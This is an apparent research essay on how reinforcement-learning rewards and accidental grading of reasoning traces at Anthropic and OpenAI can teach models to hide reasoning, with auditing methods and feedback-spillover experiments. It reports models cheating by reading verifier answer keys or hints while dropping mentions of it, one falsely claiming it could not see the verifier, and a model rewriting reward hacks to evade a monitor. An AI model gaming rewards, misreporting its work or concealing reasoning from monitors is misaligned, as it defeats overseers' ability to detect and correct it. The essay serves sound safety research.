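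A developer could easily mistake the rule about hints for a matter of style. In the diagnosis test in OpenAI's suite, the patient's own guess is always correct. A developer might reward traces that don't mention the guess, hoping to make the model's diagnoses more independent. But the output reward favors correct diagnoses, and using the guess is an easy way to reach them. The model can satisfy both rewards by relying on the guess and writing a medical argument that leaves it out. To make the diagnoses more independent, the developer would have to change the output reward, for instance by including many cases in which the patient is wrong.

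A fixed format is usually safe because it doesn't restrict what the model writes. DeepSeek required two markers, for example, but the model could write any reasoning between them. A template that allowed only certain steps would be riskier. If those steps were "recall a fact", "calculate" and "conclude", a model that was guessing what the grader will reward would have nowhere to write that down.

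The one-language rule shows that a trace reward can lower performance without being in conflict. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that language mixing on English maths problems rose from 25% to 100% across successive checkpoints of a small model during RL. Among the model's attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages scored higher on average than those that kept to one, so RL reinforced the mixing. A one-language reward discourages it. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that enforcing a single language significantly lowered performance, while DeepSeek reported only a slight loss for R1.

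The output reward and the language reward compete here, but a trace in one language can still accurately describe the reasoning behind the answer, which is all orthogonality requires. The lost performance suggests that the model reasons somewhat differently, and a little worse, when it has to keep to one language. It isn't evidence that the model hides anything.

Developers may sometimes get the same property without rewarding the trace. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, reports that a change to sampling effectively preserved language consistency during RL. The model drew each token only from the likelier candidates, and training applied the same restriction. DeepSeek also kept a language reward.

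That model's training recipe also shows why rewards need to be classified in combination as well as one at a time. On reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek combined a reward for the outcome with a length penalty and a language reward. A trace then has to satisfy all the trace rewards at once, and two that are harmless separately can conflict with the output reward when combined. For example, a model might be able to write a clear trace in terse notes under a 500-token limit, or in 900 tokens under a rule requiring full sentences, but there may be no clear trace that scores well under both.

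### Traces that start out incomplete

The framework assumes that the trace is transparent before the new reward is added. Kaufmann and colleagues focus on cases where the model does essential computation in the trace, and don't claim that traces are always faithful. There is decent evidence for the assumption in those cases. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade traces from five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It graded legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). The models averaged between 97% and almost 100% on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage. To check the grader, the researchers scrambled some traces and deleted steps from others, and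 the scores fell as they should.

They graded only difficult problems that the models had solved. They note that on an easy problem, the model may in effect settle on its answer first and then write the trace as a rationalisation. Coverage also measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the trace, so a neat derivation scores well even if the model reached the answer another way. The assumption therefore looks sound for hard tasks but much less so for easy ones.

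The assumption that a model needs its trace may not hold for easy misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. When the trace isn't needed, the model can change its wording to earn a trace reward without getting the answer wrong, so a conflicting reward should change the trace more easily. Chen and colleagues found that Claude models, the only ones they tested for this, had slightly more control over their traces on easier problems. The assumption also looks weaker for a model like Astra, whose traces are often short and sometimes empty. An orthogonal reward gives such a model no reason to hide more, but the model's traces may already leave out what a monitor needs.

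### Which behaviour is being monitored

The classification of a reward depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A tight token limit leaves enough room for a short plan such as "edit the test file", so it is orthogonal if the monitor is meant to detect that plan. The same limit may leave too little room for the long chain of reasoning behind a subtle deception of the user, so it is in conflict if the monitor is meant to detect that deception.

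This may be why the model that Guan and colleagues penalised for mentioning reward hacking did worse only on the impossible coding tasks, where an accurate trace would have to mention a hack. The penalty did not apply to writing about a patient's guess or a physics concept.

The developer needs to list the behaviours its monitor is supposed to catch and classify the reward separately for each one. The list will be incomplete, so a reward that is orthogonal for every listed behaviour may still be in conflict for one nobody has thought of. This seems more likely with rewards that restrict a trace's content than with rewards that restrict only its form.

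### How much pressure is too much

Classifying a reward as "in conflict" predicts that training on it can make traces misleading, but not how much training that takes. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues found that light pressure helped and strong pressure led to hiding. When OpenAI later graded some traces by accident, its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Neither result gives a threshold that a developer could apply to another model.

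The size of a penalty is a poor guide to whether it will make traces misleading. The formula DeepSeek used for R1, for example, compares attempts at the same question by subtracting their mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a trace that mentions a hint loses 0.02. If the model gets all 16 attempts right and mentions the hint in eight, the rewards are 1 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attempts that mention the hint therefore get −1 and the others get +1. They would get the same values if the penalty were 0.4, twenty times as large. Whenever all the attempts are right, only the trace reward makes their rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of its size.

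DeepSeek's report on V3.2 gives a version of the formula that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. In the same example, the small penalty would produce values of −0.01 and +0.01, and the large one −0.2 and +0.2. Two developers could therefore choose the same penalty and apply very different pressure, depending on a detail of the training algorithm unrelated to monitoring.

RL usually includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's text close to what a reference copy of the model would write, which should slow any change in the trace. But in training R1, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the trace could move further with each replacement. For V3.2, it found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could improve results in areas such as mathematics.

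### Rewards that never read the trace

If no reward is based on the trace, $R_{\text{trace}}$ is zero for every trace, so an accurate trace scores as well as any other and the two rewards cannot conflict. Yet *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can still lead a model to hide its reasoning.

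## Keeping traces out of the graders' view

The trace reward is zero only if no grader's score depends on the trace, and the safest way to ensure this is to keep the trace out of the graders' inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have both let graders see traces by mistake, and one of Anthropic's errors affected three models.

### How a grader comes to score the trace

Developers train a model in many environments, each consisting of a task, the tools and files the model may use, and code that computes the reward. When an attempt ends, this code may receive the whole transcript: the prompt, the trace, any tool calls and their results, and the final answer. If the grader is a language model, the code pastes the transcript into a prompt with an instruction such as "Score how well the assistant completed the task, from 1 to 10." Unless someone has written a step that removes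 the trace, the grader reads it too.

The trace can affect the score even if the grader's instruction doesn't mention reasoning. Suppose a model has to fill in a table of monthly sales, but the file for March is missing. In all 16 attempts, it invents a plausible figure. Four of the traces contain "I can't find March, so I'll make up a number", while the other 12 just give the figure. A grader that sees only the finished table gives every attempt 8 out of 10, so training doesn't favor any of them. A grader that sees the whole transcript gives the four attempts with admissions 3 out of 10 and the others 8. The mean is 6.75 and the standard deviation about 2.17, so under DeepSeek's formula $A$ is −1.73 for the attempts that admit the invention and +0.58 for the rest. Since the model invented the figure every time, these scores can only teach it to leave out the admission, not to stop inventing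 figures.

If a few attempts had left March blank and told the user why, the grader might have preferred them, in which case training would also have reduced the inventing. Baker and colleagues got this mixture of honesty and concealment from a deliberate penalty, whereas here nobody decided to penalise anything.

Traces can also raise a score. A trace that contains "I have checked every total twice" may persuade a grader that the work is sound, and the model then learns to write reassuring traces. If the grader is a simple program that searches the whole transcript for the correct number, the model can pass by listing several candidate answers in its trace.

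Many graders, however, would not use a trace even if they received one. For example, a program that compares the cells of a finished spreadsheet with an answer key gives the same score whatever the trace contains. The share of training in which graders had access to traces is therefore an upper limit on the share in which traces affected the reward, and the true share may be much lower.

It is especially easy to show graders the reasoning by mistake when the model is an agent. A grader often needs to see the model's clicks and commands to judge whether it operated a computer properly. The transcript has reasoning between those actions, and passing on the whole transcript is less work than picking the actions out.

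A single careless team can also expose traces to a grader. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggests that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The post calls this wild speculation, but the arithmetic makes it believable. If a developer has 200 environments and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing the trace, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. The mistake is easy to miss because nothing crashes and the model's scores keep rising.

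### Anthropic's incidents

The earliest known case at Anthropic involved Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research, drawing on Anthropic's pilot risk report for the model, reports that training exposed the model's traces to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. Since the exposure was not really a bug, an engineer could have seen the traces in the graders' inputs and had no reason to object.

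Claude Opus 4.6 had two separate technical errors. One affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood Research thinks this error could still have affected the model's behaviour, because the last part of training may be particularly influential.

The other error was far larger, and it also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released to a limited set of customers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the error exposed Mythos Preview's traces to reward code in about 8% of RL episodes (individual attempts at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, the graders most likely to react to a trace's content. Anthropic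 gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview, while a later review by Redwood Research applies it to all three models.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. One relevant test, SHADE-Arena, requires a model to carry out a hidden side task while doing its main one. Among transcripts with long traces, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control its trace. The comparison can't show that the grading error caused this change, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors and Opus 4.6 was subject to the same error.

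Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. The test can't detect whether training removed something from the trace, such as an admission, because the paraphrase would lack it too.

The damage to Anthropic's safety argument was limited because the argument relied very little on traces. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's trace fully shows its reasoning. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in Mythos Preview's trace, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. Still, Anthropic conceded that the various errors it found while developing the model reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

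Redwood Research criticizes the repetition more harshly. It estimates that a few person-hours of checking should have been enough to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most faulty environments before Mythos Preview trained on them. Redwood is estimating a company's internal work from outside, but the checks would have been worthwhile unless its estimates are too low by a very large factor.

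### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of this pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect trace grading automatically, ran it over past training runs and found several cases. The earlier lack of reported incidents was weak evidence, because a company that doesn't scan its runs will find few.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its post on the subject and revised it after criticism. According to Redwood's review, language-model graders had been able to read traces in some of the RL training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. (A trajectory is the full record of one attempt.)

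OpenAI offered two lines of evidence that this did little harm. For one, it compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the trace. Those scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different prompts.

The other evidence was that the monitorability score stayed steady. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, which is the closest thing to a proper control run in any of these incidents. OpenAI did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

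OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately exposed traces to graders and checked whether properties such as how confident the traces sounded would change. The amounts of RL it tried were not enough to change these properties. All but one of the experiments put more samples under pressure than accidental exposure had in any released model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), in a section updated in April, reports that the model's overall monitorability is somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking's and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The model did much worse than before on tests of whether stored memories bias its answers and on tests of scheming, meaning covert misconduct.

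OpenAI read samples by hand and concluded that much of the decline probably came from the tests. In the memory test, the monitor flagged many traces that openly used the hint, but the answer grader did not judge the final answers biased, so the flags counted as false alarms. In the scheming test, the monitor often flagged behaviour as suspicious when the answer grader did not count it as the specific failure under study. The monitor also missed some failures, such as when the model attempted something improper and then admitted it. There were also few positive cases.

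The explanation of the memory result is fairly convincing, since a trace that openly uses a hint is hardly an example of hiding. The scheming result is harder to interpret because traces on that test had also become much shorter. OpenAI plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has repaired them, so for a while the cards will lack one of the tests most closely related to what a trace-reading grader might have damaged. The decline can't be attributed to accidental grading, because GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking differ in many other ways.

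### Admissions too rare to measure

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. His main objection was that training could have removed something important from the traces without changing either of OpenAI's measurements.

He gives an example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader scored, the model's trace mentions that it wants power for itself. The grader marks those trajectories down and scores all the others exactly as it would have without the trace. Over the course of training, the model stops mentioning the goal, although it may still have it. The share of all trajectories in which the grader penalised an admission is

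$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in every 100,000. (The review prints the product as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high.) In a hypothetical run of ten million trajectories, that would be 150.

Comparing graders would not detect this. In the example, access to the trace changes one score in a thousand. Redwood Research considers it plausible that two graders with slightly different prompts and no access to the trace would disagree 3% of the time, in which case even a 1% effect could go unnoticed. The monitorability score would probably not reflect it either. OpenAI's suite tests for behaviors such as using a hint or tampering with a coding task, and a model could keep writing about all of these after it stopped mentioning its goals.

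Whether so few penalties could change a model depends on the scale of the training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader reacted to the trace in 1% of the trajectories it scored, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure, or up to 150 million at the example's rate of 0.1%. The reviewer worries that even a very small fraction of a run this size could be more RL than almost any published experiment on how quickly traces degrade has used.

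He assumes that a weak effect on many trajectories is equivalent to a strong effect on proportionally fewer. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth as much of the spread in the reward as everything else combined, training on a million trajectories should change the trace about as much as training on 100 in which only the trace affected the reward. He says he knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, and that the companies' RL teams probably know much more.

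Under DeepSeek's formula for R1, the pressure on a trace can be far out of proportion to the penalty, because the penalty's size can cancel out. If 15 of 16 attempts tie and the other loses a little reward for an admission, its $A$ is about −3.9, however small the loss. A grader's scores usually vary more than this, which would dilute the effect, but a developer can't assume that a slight preference in the grader puts only slight pressure on the trace.

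The example is also worth taking seriously because a model can fill in a spreadsheet without mentioning its goals, so the difficulty that Kaufmann and colleagues had in optimising conflicting rewards would offer little protection here. The other 98.5% of trajectories wouldn't repair the damage, since a grader that can't see the trace can't reward candour. OpenAI's experiments on confident-sounding traces don't settle the matter either. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties they covered, but he expects different properties to change at different speeds and would like to see the experiments repeated with rare admissions.

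The example also assumes that nobody noticed the admissions before they disappeared. People and monitors at OpenAI read many trajectories, and a thousandth of the affected ones would still be a lot of traces about wanting power. Redwood Research allows that OpenAI may already know that this didn't happen. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. His personal judgement was that there was about a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or of something comparably concerning.

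Even if it did happen, a monitor would probably find the trace about as useful as before for catching a harmful action as the model works it out, because the model would still write out its plan. The reviewer separates this use from learning what a model is inclined to want or do, which the trace can't show if the model has stopped mentioning its goals. The more serious consequence is that researchers lose early evidence of a problem, and later models may also stop mentioning their goals if they train on this one's text.

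How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer thinks the post looks very reasonable if the undisclosed facts are favourable, a bit worse if one counts only the evidence OpenAI shared, and "absolutely not convincing" if one suspects the company of choosing what to report. For readers outside the company, counting only the shared evidence seems fairest. On that basis, there is a moderately strong case that the accidents did no broad damage, but very little evidence about rare statements.

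### Auditing the graders

The most direct check is to read what the graders receive. Redwood Research suggests taking 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model and looking for traces. If a share $p$ of the inputs contains a trace, the chance that none of $n$ random samples contains one is $(1-p)^n$. With 100 samples, that chance is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%, for Anthropic's 8% error, and about 99% for an error that affects 0.01% of inputs.

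| Share of samples with the fault | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | Practically zero | 36 |
| 1.5% | 22% | Practically zero | About 200 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | About 30,000 |

Developers usually don't need to read 30,000 transcripts to find these faults. The faults tend to sit in the code of particular environments, so a developer can check a few inputs from each environment, however small its part in training. Checking three inputs from each of 500 environments means reading 1,500 inputs, and it catches any fault that is always present in an environment. This method also works before the first training run, when there is no production data to sample. It can miss a fault that appears only occasionally, such as when the usual grader fails and a backup receives the full transcript.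 It is also worth taking some extra samples from the end of training, because the small Opus 4.6 error occurred there.

An inspector who reads the graders' inputs has to know that they shouldn't contain a trace. Redwood Research makes its claim about the 100 samples only for an inspector who has been clearly told this, and it suspects that miscommunication may have been a continuing problem at Anthropic.

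Reading the inputs shows whether a grader can see the trace, but not whether the trace changes its score. For that, Redwood Research proposes changing the trace and nothing else. In practice, the test could run as follows:

1. Take a random sample of finished attempts from each environment.
2. Score each one twice without changing anything, to find out how much the grader's scores vary anyway.
3. Replace or edit the trace, keep the tool calls and the answer identical, and score the attempt again.
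4. Check whether the edits move the scores by more than rescoring does.

If the reward code is an ordinary program that always gives the same score for the same input, a single score that changes when only the trace is changed proves that the code responds to the trace. A language-model grader has to be tested more times because its scores vary. Suppose its score for the same transcript has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two scorings then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so detecting an average shift of 0.1 points at two standard errors takes about 200 pairs of scorings. Detecting a shift of 0.01 points takes about 20,000. A computer can run that many overnight, but a person couldn't read that many transcripts in a month.

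The choice of edit matters more than the number of attempts. Swapping in a random trace from another attempt would reveal whether tone affects a grader's scores, but it would almost never reveal a reaction to an admission that occurs once in a thousand traces. To test for that, a developer can insert the admission directly. If adding a sentence such as "I'll make this figure up" or "I want more access than they've given me" to 200 traces lowers their scores, then the grader penalises candour, however rarely it comes up in training. This would test the part of Redwood's example that OpenAI's comparison of averages couldn't. The developer could then search the stored traces to see how often the model wrote such things in the affected trajectories, and whether it wrote them less as training went on.

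Neither check covers environments added after it is run, so OpenAI's automatic scan is a better model. Redwood Research thinks it may reliably solve this particular problem at the company. Such a scan could compare each grader's input with the trace of the same attempt and flag long stretches of shared text. Alternatively, it could search the graders' inputs for a random string planted in the trace during a trial run. The planted string gives fewer false alarms, since a final answer often repeats sentences from the trace.

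Better still, the shared training code can remove the trace before any environment's reward code receives the transcript, so that no team has to remember to do it. A team that wants the trace then has to get approval. Monitors still need the full transcript, so the code has to send it to them separately and make sure that their verdicts don't affect any reward.

Hiding the trace from the grader removes what is often the best evidence that the model cheated, so a convincing invention will get full marks. In the sales example, a grader that sees only the table can't detect that the March figure is false. The remedy is to give the grader better evidence about the work itself. With the list of source files, it can check that March was missing and mark down any table that contains a March figure, whether or not the model admitted the invention in its trace. This takes more effort than handing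 over the transcript, but it penalises the invention without also penalising the model for admitting it.

### What developers have undertaken to do

Anthropic says its practice is not to train against any monitoring that reads traces or a network's activations. It lists two exceptions for Mythos Preview: the 8% error, and the use of filters with access to traces to screen some of the example transcripts from earlier models that Anthropic trained it on. The company also doesn't directly train against its training monitors, its alignment audits or its monitors of deployed models, though it does act on what they find. Its description of these practices includes no promise about what happens after another lapse.

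In an experiment described in the same document, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the 50-edit version unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against this monitor. But a grader that accidentally reads traces does provide repeated feedback, as scores instead of explanations, over far more than 50 attempts.

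In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this standard as a goal and expects its guidelines to change. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Others call for live monitoring that can pause a run and for tamper-proof storage of transcripts, which would also make it easier to investigate a grading fault afterwards.

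By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. If those reviews cover the graders, the natural evidence to request would be the sampled inputs from each environment, the results of the trace edits and the log of the automatic scan. An outside reviewer could check this evidence without learning the size of the training run, which would get around part of the secrecy that limited Redwood's review.

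The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to RL training, so they don't cover filters like Anthropic's on example transcripts. The guideline on graders also doesn't cover human raters who see traces.

Removing the trace also doesn't stop graders from reading reasoning that the model writes elsewhere. Redwood Research observes that Claude models sometimes reason in the output, which graders are supposed to read. One of the post's authors suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training on such outputs contributes more to this than the accidental grading of traces. The review of OpenAI's disclosure similarly argues that output rewards could plausibly affect traces more than the tiny amount of accidental grading, so it would be a mistake for companies or activists to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from the trace.

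## Rewards on the final answer that change the reasoning

Grading only the final answer can still change the reasoning trace, because training applies the same reward to both. This is a problem when the grader penalizes answers for some property, such as admitting to a shortcut, because the trace may lose that property too.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) named this effect feedback spillover. Luke Marks and Jacob Drori, who posted under those names, extended the work later that year with Bryce Woodworth, Alex Cloud and Alex Turner in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*.

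### Two routes through the training update

Call the prompt $x$, the trace $z$ and the output $y$. A model with weights $\theta$ writes the trace with probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ and then the output with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$. The probability of the whole text is the product of the two, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

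REINFORCE, the simple RL method used in the first experiments, moves the weights after each attempt in the direction

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \; + \; R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that would most quickly increase the quantity after it. The first term therefore adjusts how likely the trace is, and the second adjusts how likely the output is. The reward $R(y)$ depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms. DeepSeek's formula works the same way, with the relative score $A$ in place of $R$.

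If the reward is a task reward minus a penalty on the output, $R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) - P(y)$, the first term of the gradient includes $-P(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, which makes a trace less likely when the output after it is penalised. Later words depend on earlier ones, so a trace that openly discusses a cheat tends to precede an answer that mentions it. Penalising those mentions therefore favours traces that don't discuss the cheat, an effect called conditional feedback spillover.

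The second term includes $-P(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, which is supposed to change only the output. But the same weights produce both the output and the trace, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may start to avoid it in its trace too, an effect called parametric feedback spillover. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists using one model for both the trace and the output among the reasons monitorability could be lost, along with monitor penalties and accidental grading.

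### Why the silent trace wins

Suppose a model passes every test by reading the answer key. Its reasoning trace is either candid, meaning it mentions the key, or silent, meaning it doesn't. Either way, the model earns a task reward of 1. A grader that sees only the model's final message subtracts 0.5 if that message mentions the key. The final message mentions the key after 80% of candid traces, since the model tends to repeat what it has just written, and after 20% of silent ones.

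The average rewards are

$$\text{candid: } 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6 \qquad \text{silent: } 1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

If the model starts out writing candid and silent traces equally often, the average reward is 0.75. Candid traces score 0.15 below that and silent traces 0.15 above, so training makes silent traces more common. The trend won't reverse as long as the two percentages stay the same. The model still reads the key every time but stops mentioning it, even though no grader has read a trace.

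Under Kaufmann and colleagues' framework, this example would have a trace reward of zero, so there would be no conflict. In practice, however, each trace has an implicit reward, which is the average score of the outputs that follow it. Candid traces have a lower implicit reward than silent ones, so the effect is similar to a small penalty on candour.

The average rewards for the two kinds of trace differ by the size of the penalty times the difference in how often it applies, or $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.3$. The model could close this gap by learning to leave the key out of its message after writing a candid trace. If the message mentioned the key after only 20% of candid traces, both kinds would earn an average of 0.9 and the conditional pressure would stop. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the model learns to edit its messages faster than it learns to write less candid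 traces. Equal rewards wouldn't bring back any candid traces lost in the meantime. Learning to edit messages also changes the shared weights, which may make the traces less candid by the parametric route.

Making the penalty smaller may not help either, because DeepSeek's formula for R1 can cancel out its size. If every attempt in a group is right and half of them incur the penalty, the formula gives candid traces an average of −0.6 and silent ones +0.6, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.05.

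### The detector and the answer key

The first experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Runs that penalised a word subtracted $\min(an, b)$ from the reward, where $n$ is the number of times the word appeared in the output, $a$ is the penalty for each use and $b$ is the maximum penalty.

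In one puzzle, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learns which of them set off a detector. It then has to predict whether a new object will set it off and briefly explain its answer. lukemarks and colleagues penalised the word "detector" in the explanation. The word also became rarer in the reasoning traces, and in one run, which they say they picked for its clarity, it disappeared. The result shows that a habit spreads from the output to the trace, but it doesn't involve hiding bad behaviour, since a model can solve the puzzle without using the word.

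Their second task did involve cheating. The model has to find the size of the largest connected block of ones in a grid of zeros and ones. It submits its answer by running a program, `verifier.py`, which stores the correct answer in the variable `GROUND_TRUTH`. The researchers added a random number to the stored answer so that an honest solution would always fail. To pass, the model has to open the file and read the answer, or edit the file to accept anything. A pass therefore proves that the model cheated, whatever its trace contains.

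When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost disappeared from the trace, with no loss in performance. The traces usually referred to "the answer" instead. That would defeat a monitor that searches for the phrase, but a person who read that the verifier expects the answer 22 would have little trouble seeing what had happened, and a language model probably would too.

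A second penalty was harder to satisfy with a synonym. GPT-4.1 mini read the trained model's explanation of each command, but not the command or the trace, and judged whether the trained model was reading the verifier's code. Early in training, traces openly discussed the stored value. Later traces attempted the puzzle again, as if the model had never opened the file. In most attempts, the output claimed that the model couldn't see the verifier's code, even though the model had read it in the same turn. Runs without the penalty contained no such claims.

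The wording of the judge's prompt may have encouraged this, because it called for a penalty only if there was no doubt that the model was reading the code and doing no legitimate reasoning. An explanation that talks about solving the puzzle properly creates some doubt, so it could let the model escape the penalty. Training with a different threshold might have produced a different evasion.

### Hints and polynomials

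In their second set of experiments, Drori and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs. To measure how the traces changed, they ran the grader's output check on the traces too, but did not use the result in training. They call this measure the monitor's detection rate.

When the terminal task was repeated with the larger Qwen3-8B, a penalty on the word "verifier" reduced the detection rate to about zero, while the model still nearly always submitted the right answer. With a language-model judge, the rate fell from about 17% without a penalty to about 6% with one, so the judge missed most of the cheating even without an output penalty. Reading a number from a file takes almost no reasoning, and a model can easily do it without writing about it.

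In another task, Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer. The researchers chose the "correct" answer at random and put it in the hint, so the model could do reliably well only by using the hint. A judge penalised outputs that mentioned it. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its trace. This is probably the clearest of the four cases, because the task proves that the model used the hint, and a monitor would want to find a mention of that in the trace.

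The last task is less clear. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the output penalty applied to writing the derivative in fully expanded form. For $(x-1)^2(x+2)$, a model can expand the derivative to $3x^2 - 3$ and then factor that, or it can use the product rule, which gives $2(x-1)(x+2) + (x-1)^2$, and take out the common factor $(x-1)$. Both methods give $3(x-1)(x+1)$, but the second doesn't produce $3x^2 - 3$ along the way. The prompt included examples of the product rule, but Qwen-14B ignored them until it had some training.

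In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the expanded derivative disappeared from the trace under the penalty. A reader objected that the model had hidden nothing, because the behaviour under study was writing the expanded derivative and the model had stopped doing so. One of the paper's authors agreed that this was not an example of obfuscation, and described the task as a case where an output penalty greatly changed the kind of reasoning in the trace. An output penalty that seems to concern presentation can apparently change the method a model uses to solve a problem.

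### Mind and face, and reward targeting

The two routes suggest two remedies. Parametric spillover needs shared weights, so a developer can use one model, the "mind", to write the trace and another, the "face", to read it and write the output. The idea comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who originally called it "Shoggoth and Face". (A summariser that rewrites traces for users can also serve as a kind of face.) If the mind has weights $\theta_m$ and the face has weights $\theta_f$, the updates are

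$$R(y)\,\nabla_{\theta_m} \log \pi_{\theta_m}(z \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(y)\,\nabla_{\theta_f} \log \pi_{\theta_f}(y \mid x, z)$$

Training on how to phrase an output now changes only the face. But the mind is still trained on the whole reward, including the penalty, so candid traces in the example above would still earn 0.6 and silent ones 0.9.

Reward targeting deals with that by dropping the penalty from the trace's update:

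$$R_{\text{task}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \; + \; \bigl(R_{\text{task}}(y) - P(y)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

In the example, both traces now earn 1, so training does not push toward silence. Reward targeting alone leaves the parametric route open, so Drori and colleagues tested it and the separate face individually and together. The training reward in their results is the task reward minus the output penalty.

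| Task | Model | Effect of the output penalty on the trace | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, penalty on a word | Qwen3-8B | Detection rate fell to about zero | Detection about 85%, training reward still high |
| Terminal, judge | Qwen3-8B | Fell from about 17% to 6% | Detection about 21%, training reward about 0.53 compared with 0.45 for the penalty alone |
| Polynomials | Qwen-14B | Expanded derivative vanished | Expanded derivative in about 26% of traces, training reward unchanged |
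| Questions with hints | Qwen3-4B | Hint mentioned much less often | Detection close to the unpenalised level, training reward near zero |

The remedies worked well on the terminal task, and on the polynomials they brought back most of the expanded derivatives. When they were used together on the hint questions, the model kept mentioning the hint in its traces but scored very poorly on the measure it was being trained on. Each remedy alone also preserved these mentions and lowered the reward less.

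It isn't clear why the results on the hint questions were so poor. The training reward is a sum, so it can fall because the model gives fewer right answers or because its outputs incur more penalties. Perhaps a face can easily drop a forbidden word after reading a candid trace, but finds it harder to explain an answer without mentioning the only reason for it. If so, the loss of reward would be large where the model has to give a false account of itself to avoid the output penalty.

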